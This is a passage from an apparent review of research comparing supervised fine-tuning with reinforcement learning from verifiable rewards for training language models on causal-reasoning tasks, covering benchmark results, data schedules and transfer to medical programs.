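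On the full, unfiltered set of 8,000 counterfactual questions, RLVR scored 66.2% compared with 51.0% for SFT at 7B, and 73.3% compared with 59.2% at 32B. The filter removes about nine in ten of these questions. The training questions were also unfiltered, so a model could probably get most of its rewards on counterfactual questions without combining the observation with the intervention.

Simpler counterfactuals gave a clearer result. Lu and colleagues took 790 of them from CLadder, each with three or four variables and deterministic rules, and rewrote them in the notation of the training questions. RLVR on counterfactuals raised the 7B model's accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9%, while the SFT model scored 61.1%. The 32B model already scored 99.0% before RLVR and scored 99.7% after it. SFT lowered the 32B model's accuracy from 81.4% to 70.6% when it answered immediately.

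Training also carried over between levels. The 7B model scored 87.5% on interventions after RLVR on association questions alone, close to the 90.4% it reached by training on interventions. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. After RLVR on interventions, the model scored 39.7% on association questions, compared with 57.4% from direct training. The 32B model lost much less in that direction, scoring 74.1% compared with 78.0% from direct training. At both sizes, RLVR beat SFT in every comparison across levels.

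### Worked solutions without a reward

Unlike the SFT models, the RLVR models had the advantages of writing out their reasoning and learning from rewards. To separate the effects of the two, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model with one round of rejection sampling, sampling 32 solutions to each training question.

| Test level | SFT on bare answers | SFT on the model's own correct solutions | RLVR |
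|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 58.2 | 75.8 | 90.4 |
| Association | 40.4 | 40.4 | 57.4 |
| Counterfactual | 15.3 | 10.3 | 13.6 |

On intervention questions, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written solutions closed a little more than half of the gap between SFT on bare answers and RLVR. It did not help on association questions, where the paper describes a slight improvement but its table shows both SFT models at 40.4%.

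RLVR also usually scored higher than training on the model's own solutions when the model was tested on a different level from the one it was trained on. After training on association questions, the model scored 87.5% on interventions with RLVR and 70.2% with its own solutions. The one exception was training on interventions and testing on association, where the model scored 39.7% with RLVR and 42.1% with its own solutions.

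Lu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and learning from fresh attempts both contribute to RLVR's lead. The experiment supports the first part on interventions, but it does not isolate the second. RLVR differed from the other method in at least three ways:

- **Freshness.** RLVR kept sampling from the model as it improved, while the SFT solutions all came from the untrained model.
- **Errors.** RLVR made wrong attempts less probable, while SFT never used them.
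- **Quantity.** RLVR ran for 7,500 steps with 8 questions per step and 32 attempts per question, which makes 1.92 million attempts. The SFT data came from 256,000.

The SFT data also leaned toward easy questions, because a question the untrained model always got right could supply 32 solutions, while one it never got right supplied none. This may be why training on the model's own solutions helped so little on the hardest interventions, where SFT scored 21.6% and RLVR scored 58.6%.

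### Solutions from a stronger model

Vashishtha and colleagues gave their SFT models better material to imitate by using long solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. This teacher had up to eight tries at each of 5,500 counterfactual questions about if-else programs, and 88.9% of the resulting solutions listed exactly the right set of outcomes. Qwen2.5-Instruct models at 1.5B, 3B and 7B then trained on those solutions. For RLVR, the same models attempted if-else questions themselves and earned a reward only for an exactly correct list.

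The tests used new if-else programs and three kinds of program that never appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct lists, with F1 in brackets.

| Size | Training | If-else | Longer nesting | Three hidden inputs | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 5.3 (19.3) | 12.8 (26.5) | 7.4 (9.5) | 0.8 (1.9) |
| | SFT | 44.4 (62.7) | 32.0 (51.3) | 20.7 (21.4) | 2.4 (2.8) |
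| | RLVR | 20.2 (34.7) | 39.6 (50.3) | 25.2 (25.5) | 4.2 (5.0) |
| 3B | None | 11.8 (32.1) | 16.7 (38.7) | 11.1 (14.0) | 2.7 (5.4) |
| | SFT | 53.2 (70.8) | 34.7 (55.4) | 21.6 (22.8) | 2.2 (2.6) |
| | RLVR | 55.2 (74.8) | 39.3 (55.9) | 35.9 (36.9) | 10.5 (12.9) |
| 7B | None | 13.9 (38.8) | 28.2 (54.9) | 17.9 (21.6) | 3.3 (7.3) |
| | SFT | 59.0 (75.8) | 41.7 (61.4) | 23.3 (24.9) | 2.1 (2.5) |
| | RLVR | 67.8 (81.7) | 58.3 (75.0) | 36.3 (40.3) | 8.1 (11.2) |

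SFT raised exact accuracy on new if-else programs by 39 to 45 points. It also improved exact accuracy on longer nesting and on three hidden inputs at every model size, although the gain with three hidden inputs shrank from 13 points at 1.5B to 5 points at 7B. Among the code tests, SFT lowered accuracy only on while-loops, and only at 3B and 7B. These results, which Vashishtha and colleagues report in a table, support a narrower conclusion than theirs. They conclude that the gains on if-else programs did not generalize, and they also state in their abstract that SFT lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

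RLVR still beat SFT on exact accuracy in all nine comparisons on unfamiliar programs, and lost only on the familiar if-else programs with the 1.5B model. The paper summarizes the improvement as 1.5 to 2 times the original accuracy. That fits the 7B model's F1 scores, but the gains in exact accuracy are larger.

Although RLVR multiplied the 7B model's very low while-loop score, the model still answered only about one while-loop question in twelve correctly. The SFT models failed on these questions even though their teacher answered 63.1% of them correctly. Training on the teacher's solutions to other programs did not give the SFT models its general ability.

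The hardest transfer test replaced code with arithmetic word problems. In one of them, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food and an unknown service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. What would 11 trays have cost? The intended solution has the usual three steps:

1. Six trays cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88 before fees, so the fees come to $3.00, or $0.50 per tray.
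2. Change the number of trays to 11 and keep the fee.
3. The new total is 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

Before training, the smallest, middle and largest models solved 9%, 22% and 39% of these problems. Vashishtha and colleagues report that RLVR on code raised accuracy at every size, with reliable gains as the models grew, while SFT on code consistently failed to transfer. This is their best evidence that a model can learn something from programs and apply it to prose.

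It is less certain that the models learned to infer hidden quantities. In Ravi's problem, every cost is proportional to the number of trays, so a model can get the right answer, $648.78, by calculating 353.88 × 11 / 6 without working out the fee. This shortcut fails on some of the other problems, where the hidden cost is a flat charge. Separate scores for the two kinds of problem would show how much the shortcut matters.

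The study also changes several things at once between SFT and RLVR. The SFT models were trained on 5,500 fixed solutions twice, while each RLVR model generated 576,000 attempts of its own. The teacher's solutions may also have been too long or too different in style for small models to learn from well. Vashishtha and colleagues did not train a model on its own correct solutions, which would have helped separate these explanations.

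### Five training methods on the same tasks

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) compares a wider range of methods. Its dataset, CauGym, covers seven tasks. Six also appear in UniCo: the average treatment effect, the effect on the treated, the natural direct and indirect effects, and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The seventh is the controlled direct effect, which measures how much x changes y while an intermediate variable stays at a chosen value.

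The systems have ten yes-or-no variables, some with realistic names and others with random strings of letters. Each variable follows the rule

x = 1 if u ≤ sigmoid(b + Σ w × parent), otherwise x = 0

where u is a noise value spread evenly between 0 and 1, b and the weights w are random numbers, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Each question names the task, lists the arrows in the graph and supplies the probabilities needed. A full answer usually contains a number to four decimal places and a yes or no.

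The team started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and gave it a "cold start", a brief round of SFT on a small amount of data. From there they applied five methods separately:

- **SFT** used 3,500 worked solutions. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, wrote them with the correct derivation in front of it.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) used 3,500 pairs of good and bad solutions, and trained the model to prefer the good one in each pair.
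- **KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) used the same kind of material, but labeled each solution as good or bad on its own.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) rewarded the model's own attempts. A second network estimated the expected reward, and the update depended on whether an attempt did better or worse than that.
- **GRPO** also rewarded the model's own attempts, but compared each one with others in its group.

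PPO and GRPO count as RLVR here. DPO and KTO learn from a fixed set of solutions, so they can use bad examples but not the mistakes the model makes as it trains.

The main test was CaLM, which two of the three researchers had helped create. The team also made several variants of CaLM. One kept only questions that require back-door adjustment, another added two irrelevant facts to each question, and a third removed two necessary facts. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

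| Training | CaLM | Back-door adjustment required | Irrelevant facts added | Necessary facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 51.0 | 39.2 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| SFT | 70.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 54.4 |
| DPO | 52.4 | 39.0 | 48.3 | 55.3 |
| KTO | 57.4 | 38.2 | 51.3 | 56.6 |
| PPO | 92.1 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The two reward algorithms, PPO and GRPO, scored much higher than the other methods on every test. Their scores were similar, so the details of GRPO cannot explain most of the advantage. DPO's weak results suggest that showing a model prepared examples of bad reasoning is not enough to match these scores either.

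The largest difference appeared when the team reworded the questions and removed the line that names the task. The model then had to infer from the question that it was about, for example, a natural indirect effect. PPO and GRPO averaged 89.6%, about 3 points below their CaLM scores. SFT fell by 30.7 points to 39.5%, not far above the cold-start model's roughly 34%. Rewording the questions but keeping the task's name lowered SFT's score much less, to 62.2%.

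Scores on the set with missing facts are harder to interpret. The prompt includes an instruction to reply with a fixed phrase if the information is insufficient, which is the case for every question in the set, so a model that used the phrase too readily would score well. A mixture of complete and incomplete questions would have tested whether the model can tell them apart.

Other starting models gave less uniform results:

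| Starting model | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.1 | 41.1 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.4 | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3 | 56.0 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.6 | 72.7 | 91.6 |

GRPO scored highest on CaLM with every model, leading SFT by 9 to 30 points. However, Mistral-7B scored higher with SFT (42.1%) than with GRPO (36.3%) when the questions contained irrelevant facts. Chen and colleagues also used GRPO to train on questions with realistic names only. The 14B model still scored 89.1% on CaLM, but just 52.7% when the question did not name the task, so meaningless names seem to have made the training more robust. Scores on three ordinary mathematics tests hardly changed under any method.

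CauGym's comparison with larger models is less informative. Its GRPO model scored 93.5% on CaLM, compared with 57.0% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the team built its training questions by copying CaLM's construction method, so of the three, only the GRPO model had practiced on the test's formats and conventions.

At least one of those conventions is odd. In a printed example about the effect on the treated, "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and in 5.11% of cases with high congestion. The question asks whether, in the cases with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The answer is no, because the chance would have dropped from about 44% to 5%. The answer key has "Yes" and 0.3847, because its formula subtracts the hypothetical case from the actual one. A model that correctly answered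 the question as written would therefore be marked wrong.

Both o3 (30%) and DeepSeek-R1-0528 (22%) had their lowest scores on the effect on the treated, while the GRPO model scored 90%. If other questions follow the same template, part of that difference comes from the GRPO model having learned the answer key's convention. All five training methods used data with this convention, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with o3.

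### Finding a hidden cause in advertising data

The questions so far give the system's rules or probabilities. In *TRACE*, a model must instead use data, as an analyst would, to work out why an online advertising campaign's results suddenly changed.

The simulator creates a campaign with a budget, a bidding strategy and a normal volume of impressions (occasions on which someone sees an ad). It runs the campaign normally for a period, then introduces a hidden cause and simulates an equally long second period. The cause can change three things: the total number of impressions, how they divide among segments such as countries or devices, and the rates within a segment. Each rate follows the rule

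rate = normal rate × campaign quality × effect of the cause

and applies to clicks per impression, purchases per click or cost per click. The effect may start at once, after a delay or gradually. Random variation and seasonal changes make it harder to spot.

Eleven of the twelve possible answers are causes, and the twelfth is that nothing happened beyond ordinary noise. Some causes affect the whole campaign, such as products going out of stock. Others move impressions between segments, or affect only one segment, such as stronger competition in one country. A separate program checks the data that the model will see and rejects any case where the cause shows too weakly or another cause would fit equally well.

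The model investigates by writing Python and database queries. It must name the cause and, if only one segment is affected, describe that segment exactly. "Full attribution" means getting both right. Because the simulator introduced the cause, it can check the answer without human labels. The reward is

reward = 0.65 × (graded score) + 0.30 × (1 if fully correct) + 0.05 × (1 if readable)

The graded score is 0 if the cause is wrong. If the cause is right and concerns a segment, the score is

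graded score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (attributes in both descriptions) / (attributes in either description)

Suppose competition has increased for mobile users in the United States, and the model names the right cause but gives the segment as "United States". The answer includes one of the segment's two attributes, so the graded score is 0.75 and the reward is 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.05, or about 0.54. The complete answer would receive a reward of 1.

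The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. For SFT it imitated 1,200 successful investigations by Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic. For RLVR it investigated 4,472 simulated cases itself. The test had 235 new cases:

| Model | Full attribution |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, no training | 0.159 |
| RLVR only | 0.434 |
| SFT only | 0.637 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 0.757 |
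| Claude Opus 5, no training on the task | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no training on the task | 0.565 |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement, and RLVR alone did worse than SFT alone. Much of that difference arose because the RLVR-only model gave a readable final answer in only 68% of its attempts, whereas both models with SFT always gave one. About 64% of the RLVR-only model's readable answers were fully right, the same share as for the SFT model. SFT's main advantage here therefore seems to have been teaching the model to finish an investigation in the required form, although the RLVR-only model's readable answers may have come from easier cases. SFT also halved the average number of tool calls, from 22 to 11.

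RLVR after SFT helped only when the reward included a term for a fully correct answer. Without that term, RLVR reduced full attribution from 0.637 to 0.596, and the model never fully identified a segment with two attributes. A half-right description received most of the graded score, so the reward gave the model little incentive to find the second attribute. A penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model, a common precaution in RLVR, also lowered the final score from 0.757 to 0.724.

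The improvement was uneven across types of case:

| Type of case | Number of cases | SFT | SFT, then RLVR | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign | 30 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shift between segments | 21 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Segment with one attribute | 115 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Segment with two attributes | 49 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Nothing happened | 20 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

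After RLVR, the model reported a cause in about half of the cases where there was none. This barely affects the overall score because only 20 of the 235 test cases have no cause. If such cases made up more than about a quarter of the test, and the other types kept their proportions, Claude Opus 5 would score higher than the trained model. Above roughly 37%, the SFT model would too. An analyst who looks into every dip in a campaign's results could well find that as many of them have no cause.

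The team tested nothing outside the simulator. The test cases involve new campaigns, but their causes come from the same list of twelve, and the same equations generated their data. The team left unfamiliar causes and other fields, such as software failures, to future work. The results show that a model can become very good at diagnosing campaigns in this simulator, but not whether it would do better with a real advertiser's data.

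### Why imitation works in some studies and fails in others

Training on bare answers is the clearest handicap for SFT. A model that must answer immediately cannot write down intermediate results, which fits the collapse of the 7B SFT model in RLCausal once three or more variables mattered. Findings about this kind of SFT are weak evidence about SFT on worked solutions. But worked solutions did not help the same model on association questions, so bare answers are not the only problem.

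It is harder to tell whether the solutions should come from a teacher or from the model itself, because none of the four studies compared the two on the same questions. Teacher solutions worked well in TRACE, on new if-else programs and on ordinary CaLM questions, where the tests closely resembled the training data. They worked poorly when the programs contained loops, when word problems replaced code, or when the question no longer named the task. TRACE didn't test changes like these, so its good result for SFT does not conflict with the poor ones elsewhere.

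This pattern likely arises because SFT trains a model on someone else's solutions to particular problems, which don't show it how to recover from its own mistakes. Those mistakes are more common on unfamiliar problems. RLVR trains the model on its own attempts, including the bad ones. The experiments fit this explanation but do not prove it, because RLVR also used far more attempts than SFT used examples in the three studies where these can be counted. In TRACE, for example, the model made 76,800 attempts during RLVR, while SFT used 1,200 investigations.

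RLVR's results depend on what the model can already do, but there is no single starting success rate above which it works. The 3B model in RLCausal scored 16.5% on interventions before training and did worse with RLVR than with SFT. The model in TRACE and the 3B model in the if-else experiment started lower, at 15.9% and 11.8%, and both improved greatly. How a model gets its early successes may matter more. In RLCausal, the 3B model succeeded mostly on the easiest interventions. RLVR raised its score on those from 24.3% to 89.8%, but its score on the middle group fell from 10.4% to 8.6%. The model largely stopped writing out calculations because the reward had strengthened a habit that worked only on easy questions.

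A first round of SFT can give a model the competence it lacks, so that some of its attempts earn a reward during RLVR. In TRACE, RLVR reached 0.757 after SFT and 0.434 without it, and every method in CauGym began with a cold start. Lu and colleagues did not report trying this with their 3B model or on counterfactual questions, the cases where RLVR had the least success to build on.

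## Experiments on the order, amount and source of training data

The studies in the previous section compared training methods. Astorga and colleagues used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning and varied the training data. They changed the order of smaller and larger programs, the number of training questions, and the source of the programs.

Most of these experiments train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on CauSim programs with meaningless variable names. GPT-5 wrote 540 such programs, 180 for each of CauSim's three graph shapes. CauSim grows each program from one variable to ten and keeps the version at every size. Training uses the versions with 2, 4, 6 and 8 variables. The test uses 60 other programs at all ten sizes, with 3,000 intervention questions and 3,000 counterfactual questions.

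The largest training run raised accuracy on this test from 14.7% to 39.2%. Intervention accuracy rose from 15.5% to 34.9% and counterfactual accuracy from 13.9% to 43.5%. The larger gain on counterfactuals is surprising, because those questions require an extra step. It may be because a counterfactual question includes some observed values, and the model can copy the ones that the intervention does not affect. In an intervention question, it has to compute them.

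### Four schedules with 64,800 questions each

To study order, Astorga and colleagues compared four schedules:

| Schedule | Program sizes | Questions of each type, per program and size | Model that writes the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCK | 2, then 4, 6 and 8 | 15 | The latest model, updated after each size |
| AT-ONCE | 2, then 4, 6 and 8 | 15 | The original model |
| EASYONLY | 2 | 60 | The original model |
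| HARDONLY | 8 | 60 | The original model |

The number of questions is the same in each case. For BLOCK and AT-ONCE it is

540 programs × 4 sizes × 2 question types × 15 questions = 64,800

and for the other two it is

540 programs × 1 size × 2 question types × 60 questions = 64,800

BLOCK produced the most accurate model. Order cannot explain why it beat AT-ONCE, because both schedules train on small programs first and large ones last. They differ in which model writes the solutions. Under BLOCK, a model already trained on two-variable programs attempts the four-variable ones, and so on. Under AT-ONCE, the original model attempts programs of every size before any training begins. Astorga and colleagues conclude that progressively increasing the size of the programs improves learning, but no schedule presents the sizes in random or reverse order, which a test of order would need.

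An updated model could help in two ways. It solves more of the large problems, so more solutions pass the check, and its solutions may also be better to learn from. Separating these effects would require knowing how many solutions each schedule kept, which Astorga and colleagues do not report in their detailed description of the training pipeline.

In their results, an untrained 7B model answered about 63% of questions correctly at two variables, 30% at four, 17% at six and 10% at eight. With one attempt per question, those rates would leave roughly 41,000 correct solutions for EASYONLY, 19,000 for AT-ONCE and 6,000 for HARDONLY. The real numbers will differ, since the pipeline samples several attempts per question and the 3B model is weaker. But HARDONLY probably still had far fewer solutions to learn from than the others, even though it had the same number of questions.

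The training code also has an option that sets the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) according to the number of solutions. For a 3B model, the rate is three times as high with more than 17,500 solutions as with 7,500 or fewer. If the team used this option, the schedules may also have differed in learning rate.

EASYONLY had many solutions, but they may not have varied much. Suppose a program has two yes-or-no variables, each with a noise variable that takes three values. With nine combinations of noise values and three choices of which variables to flip, there are only 27 different intervention questions, so asking 60 would mean repeating many of them.

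EASYONLY and HARDONLY also train on only one size each, while the test covers ten. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) found that models trained only on hard logic problems improved on hard problems but became much worse at easier ones. Training only on easy or medium problems did not help with hard ones and sometimes made models worse at them. BLOCK's lead over EASYONLY and HARDONLY could therefore come from its mixture of sizes, regardless of their order.

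### Tests of order on other reasoning problems

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tests order more directly by comparing easy-to-hard training with random sampling on synthetic deductive problems, where a model has to combine several rules. With the same training budget, easy-to-hard training had no consistent advantage. This held across several datasets and model families, and for both SFT and reinforcement learning.

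*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that training in stages of increasing difficulty worked worse than mixing all difficulty levels together. The experiment used RLVR with a fixed budget on deductive problems and on abductive ones, which require inferring an explanation from observations. One model trained on the mixture, another in three stages, and a third in six. The mixture worked best and the six-stage schedule worst, whether the researchers defined difficulty by the depth of the reasoning or by the complexity of the problem.

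The main evidence for easy-to-hard training comes from mathematics. *Scheduling Your LLM Reinforcement Learning with Reasoning Trees* (2025) introduces a method that samples many solutions to each question and maps where they branch. A question counts as easy if correcting a few of those branches would greatly raise the model's accuracy. The method gives easy questions more weight early in RLVR and shifts the weight to hard ones later.

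The researchers also tried the reverse order with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared average scores on six mathematics tests. With one weighting formula, easy-to-hard weighting scored 47.1 and the reverse scored 45.7. With another, the scores were 48.3 and 44.7. Ordinary GRPO, which weights all questions equally, scored 44.3. The reversed schedules did slightly better than that, so some of the gain may come from something other than the order. Mapping the solutions also added about 49% to the training time, and *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* criticizes this line of work for not holding the total budget fixed.

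These results are compatible with BLOCK's success if its advantage comes from fresh solutions. RLVR always samples from the current model, so even a random mixture of problems gets fresh attempts throughout training. Rejection sampling produces them only if the researchers stop and sample again, as BLOCK does after each size. Mixing all four sizes in every round of BLOCK would test this explanation.

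### More questions about the same programs

To study the amount of data, Astorga and colleagues kept the BLOCK schedule and used 5, 15, 45 or 135 questions of each type for every program and size. With 540 programs, the totals ranged from 21,600 to 583,200 questions. Accuracy on both interventions and counterfactuals rose with each increase, and they saw no plateau.

More questions also mean more training steps, because the model normally trains on all its accepted solutions twice. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if a model trained for as many steps on fewer questions.

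A good score may not require so many questions. Astorga and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B with only five questions per program at each size from one to ten. Even with 540 programs and five questions of each type, that would be 54,000 questions, less than a tenth of the largest Qwen run. Llama's accuracy on programs with meaningless names rose from 10.6% to 40.6%. The comparison is loose because the models come from different families and Llama was trained on every size in the test, while Qwen was trained on four of the ten. Still, covering more sizes may substitute for some of the extra questions.

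The team then tested the effect of the amount of training data, using the NIH Stroke Scale, the clinical scoring sheet they had turned into a program. The small training set had 400 questions, with 50 intervention and 50 counterfactual questions at each of four program sizes. The large set had 8,000, with 1,000 of each type at each size. The team trained one model on each set with BLOCK, then tested both on 8,000 new questions about versions of the scale with one to ten variables. The model trained on more data did better at every size, and its lead grew with the size of the program.

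Four hundred questions are very few for this kind of training. Even if every one produced an accepted solution, two passes in batches of 16 would give the model only 50 updates. The training and test questions also concern the same scoring rules, so the experiment does not test transfer to another system. Comparing the large set with 8,000 questions about meaningless programs would have shown whether practice on the stroke scale itself helps more than general practice.

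### More programs, with and without more questions

Astorga and colleagues compared covering many programs briefly with covering a few thoroughly, keeping the total at 900 questions. They used 180 programs with 5 questions each, 60 with 15, or 20 with 45. The resulting accuracies differed by at most about half a percentage point.

The number of training systems made a larger difference in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026). In this paper, a "world" is a simulator whose rules are a program, and "world-time compute" means training a model on many such worlds from one field. The main example is medical diagnosis, where each world is an invented specialty with its own diseases and symptoms. The program picks a disease at random, generates symptoms typical of it, and adds a few unrelated ones. The model sees the symptoms and a description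 of every disease, and has to name the correct disease. This is an association question on the causal ladder, because the model reasons backward from an effect to its cause.

The team trained models on 60 specialties and tested them on 20 others. Accuracy rose from 37% to 66% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only from 78% to 81% for one with 32 billion, a gain that could be due to chance. Relying only on how common each disease is would score 34%, and applying the rules perfectly would score 86%, so the large model had little room to improve.

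They then varied the number of specialties, using a 7B model and a harder set of diseases. Training on only a few specialties lowered accuracy below the untrained model's 48%. Accuracy rose as they added more, and at 512 specialties it had reached 59% and was still rising toward a ceiling of 69%.

The pattern was different on List Functions, a set of human-written puzzles. Each puzzle gives examples of a hidden rule that turns one list into another, and the model has to apply the rule to a new list. Accuracy on unseen puzzles was 29% after training on 16 puzzles and 49% after 64, then leveled off. These figures come from one training run each. Three runs with 128 puzzles scored 42%, 43% and 36%, so the height of the peak at 64 may be partly due to chance.

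The two studies seem to disagree about whether more systems help, but they changed different things:

- **Total data.** Astorga and colleagues held the number of questions fixed when they compared many programs with few. Schwoebel and colleagues added worlds, which presumably added training examples too, so their curves combine breadth with volume.
- **Content of each system.** A List Functions puzzle contains one rule. A CauSim program with eight variables contains eight, so even 20 programs offer about 160 rules to practice on.
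- **What the model has to work out.** CauSim gives the model the rules as code, and so do the diagnosis prompts as descriptions. In List Functions the model has to discover the rule, which may require experience of a wider range of rules.
- **What the model imitates.** CauSim's models learn from their own written solutions, while Schwoebel and colleagues mostly train on the correct answer alone.

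Training on extra worlds helped only when they had something in common, and unrelated worlds produced no transfer to new ones. Transfer also depended on correct training answers. With 256 specialties, the team replaced a growing share of the answers with other plausible diseases and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy on unseen specialties fell from 35% with correct answers to 19% when all were wrong, below the 23% achievable from disease frequencies alone. This is direct evidence for the value of a simulator's exact answers, since the wrong ones resembled the mistakes a slightly faulty simulator would make.

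Schwoebel and colleagues also compared training on single steps with training on final results. In a set of invented worlds that change step by step, one model learned to predict the next state and another learned to predict the final state directly from the starting state. Over the number of steps used in training, the next-state model scored 70% and the final-state model 58%. Over longer sequences, the next-state model fell behind, 68% to 75%, because its errors in individual steps accumulated.

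### Programs from a language model or a random generator

Generating CauSim's programs requires many calls to a language model. A random generator takes much less compute, so Astorga and colleagues tested whether it could supply equally useful training data. They generated random graphs of binary variables and applied one rule throughout each dataset, either OR or XOR. Under OR, a variable is 1 if its noise variable or any of its direct causes is 1. Under XOR, it is 1 if an odd number of these are 1.

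They trained the 3B model on each dataset, with the same number of programs and the same settings as for a dataset of programs written by a language model. They then tested it on counterfactual questions from outside CauSim. Some came from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, which they had converted into programs, and the others from three small Bayesian networks called Asia, Cancer and Survey. The table gives accuracy in percent.

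| Test | No training | Language model's programs | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 33.0 | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| Asia | 6.0 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Cancer | 8.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Survey | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 10.8 | 18.2 | 11.2 | 12.0 |

The language model's programs led on all four tests, but about 70% of their lead in the average comes from Asia, where all 100 questions concern a single program. Without Asia, the averages are 16.7% for the language model's programs, 13.6% for OR and 14.4% for XOR. On GSM8K, which has the most varied programs, the lead is five or six questions out of 264.

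OR and XOR are also poor representatives of random generation, because neither gives a model much practice at abduction. Take the rule y = x OR u, and suppose x and y were both 1. Then u could have been 0 or 1, so if x had been 0, y could have been either too. If the team kept only questions with a single valid outcome, as in its main experiments, u would make no difference in most of the remaining OR questions, such as those that set x to 1, where y is always 1.

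Under XOR, u can always be inferred from the observation, but a model does not need to infer it. Changing x always reverses y, so the model can just flip the observed value of y. Programs written by a language model contain nested conditions and variables with several values, so such simple shortcuts are less likely to work. These programs also look more like the test programs, which could explain some of their advantage.

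In this experiment, two very simple random generators worked worse than GPT-5. The experiment did not test richer generators, such as the random probability tables in RLCausal or the code templates that Vashishtha and colleagues used. Astorga and colleagues call their comparison initial and say the result may depend on the choice of graphs, rules and noise.

### Models that write their own training programs

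Astorga and colleagues tested whether stronger language models write more useful training programs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on programs written by GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. The three trained models then answered questions about new programs by GPT-5. The table gives average accuracy in percent over programs with one to ten variables, after training with 5 or 15 questions of each type.

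| Source of the training programs | Intervention, 5 questions | Counterfactual, 5 questions | Intervention, 15 questions | Counterfactual, 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.4 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.5 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 34.8 | 36.3 |

The source of the training programs made little difference. With 15 questions, every source raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Training on GPT-5's programs gave accuracy 2 points higher on counterfactuals and half a point lower on interventions than training on the model's own programs. The untrained model's scores differ by 0.8 points between the two sets of results, so gaps of about a point mean little. The test should also have favored training on GPT-5's programs, since GPT-5 wrote the test programs.

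A model can teach itself in this way because it writes a program one rule at a time, but to answer a question about the finished program, it must follow every rule without a mistake. Before training, the 7B model correctly answered only 3 to 5% of questions about ten-variable programs. Running the program produces the answer key, so the model never has to supply it.

However, the gains were modest, and the best scores on ten-variable programs were only about 9% after training on 15 questions of each type. All three sources used the same prompts, graph shapes and meaningless names, which may have made their programs alike. The choice of writer could matter more in medicine, where a program's value depends on what the writer knows.

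Astorga and colleagues describe the experiment as a single round of self-improvement and do not claim that the process could continue indefinitely. The model can learn only from the kinds of program it writes, and CauSim's checks do not ensure variety, so a model that kept training on its own programs might see the same few patterns repeatedly. The researchers cite earlier work in which repeated training on generated data reduced the data's quality or variety, especially when generated data replaced fresh data.

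They propose tracking several measures across rounds, including the share of programs that pass, the number of distinct rules and graph patterns, and accuracy on kinds of program the model did not write. They also suggest adding simulators from other sources so that each round includes something new.

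## Tests on unseen subject matter and unseen causal structures

Most of the CauSim scores so far come from test programs that look like the training programs, including their meaningless four-letter names. Astorga and colleagues also tested their best model on medical programs, though its training included none. These programs are still Python code, and the test is as large as the one with meaningless names.

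### From meaningless names to medical programs

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt. "Trained" means trained only on programs with meaningless names.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.73 | 18.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.18 | 31.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 10.57 | 9.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 40.55 | 26.50 |
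| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.48 | 28.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.83 | 39.59 |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 44.73 | 60.88 |

Training raised the 3B Qwen model's accuracy by 24.5 points on programs with meaningless names and by 12.8 points on medical programs, so about half of the gain transferred. Llama gained 30.0 and 17.0 points, and a little more than half transferred. With thousands of questions in each test, gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

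The medical programs do not seem to be harder than the programs with meaningless names, since every untrained model except Llama scored 4 to 16 points higher on the medical ones. After training, the 3B Qwen model instead scored lower on the medical programs, so some of what it learned seems to be specific to the kind of program it practiced on.

The trained models did better on counterfactual questions than on intervention questions, but this lead was smaller on medical programs than on programs with meaningless names. Qwen's lead fell from about 9 points to 0.5, with 31.3% on counterfactuals and 30.8% on interventions. Llama's fell from 5 points to about 3.

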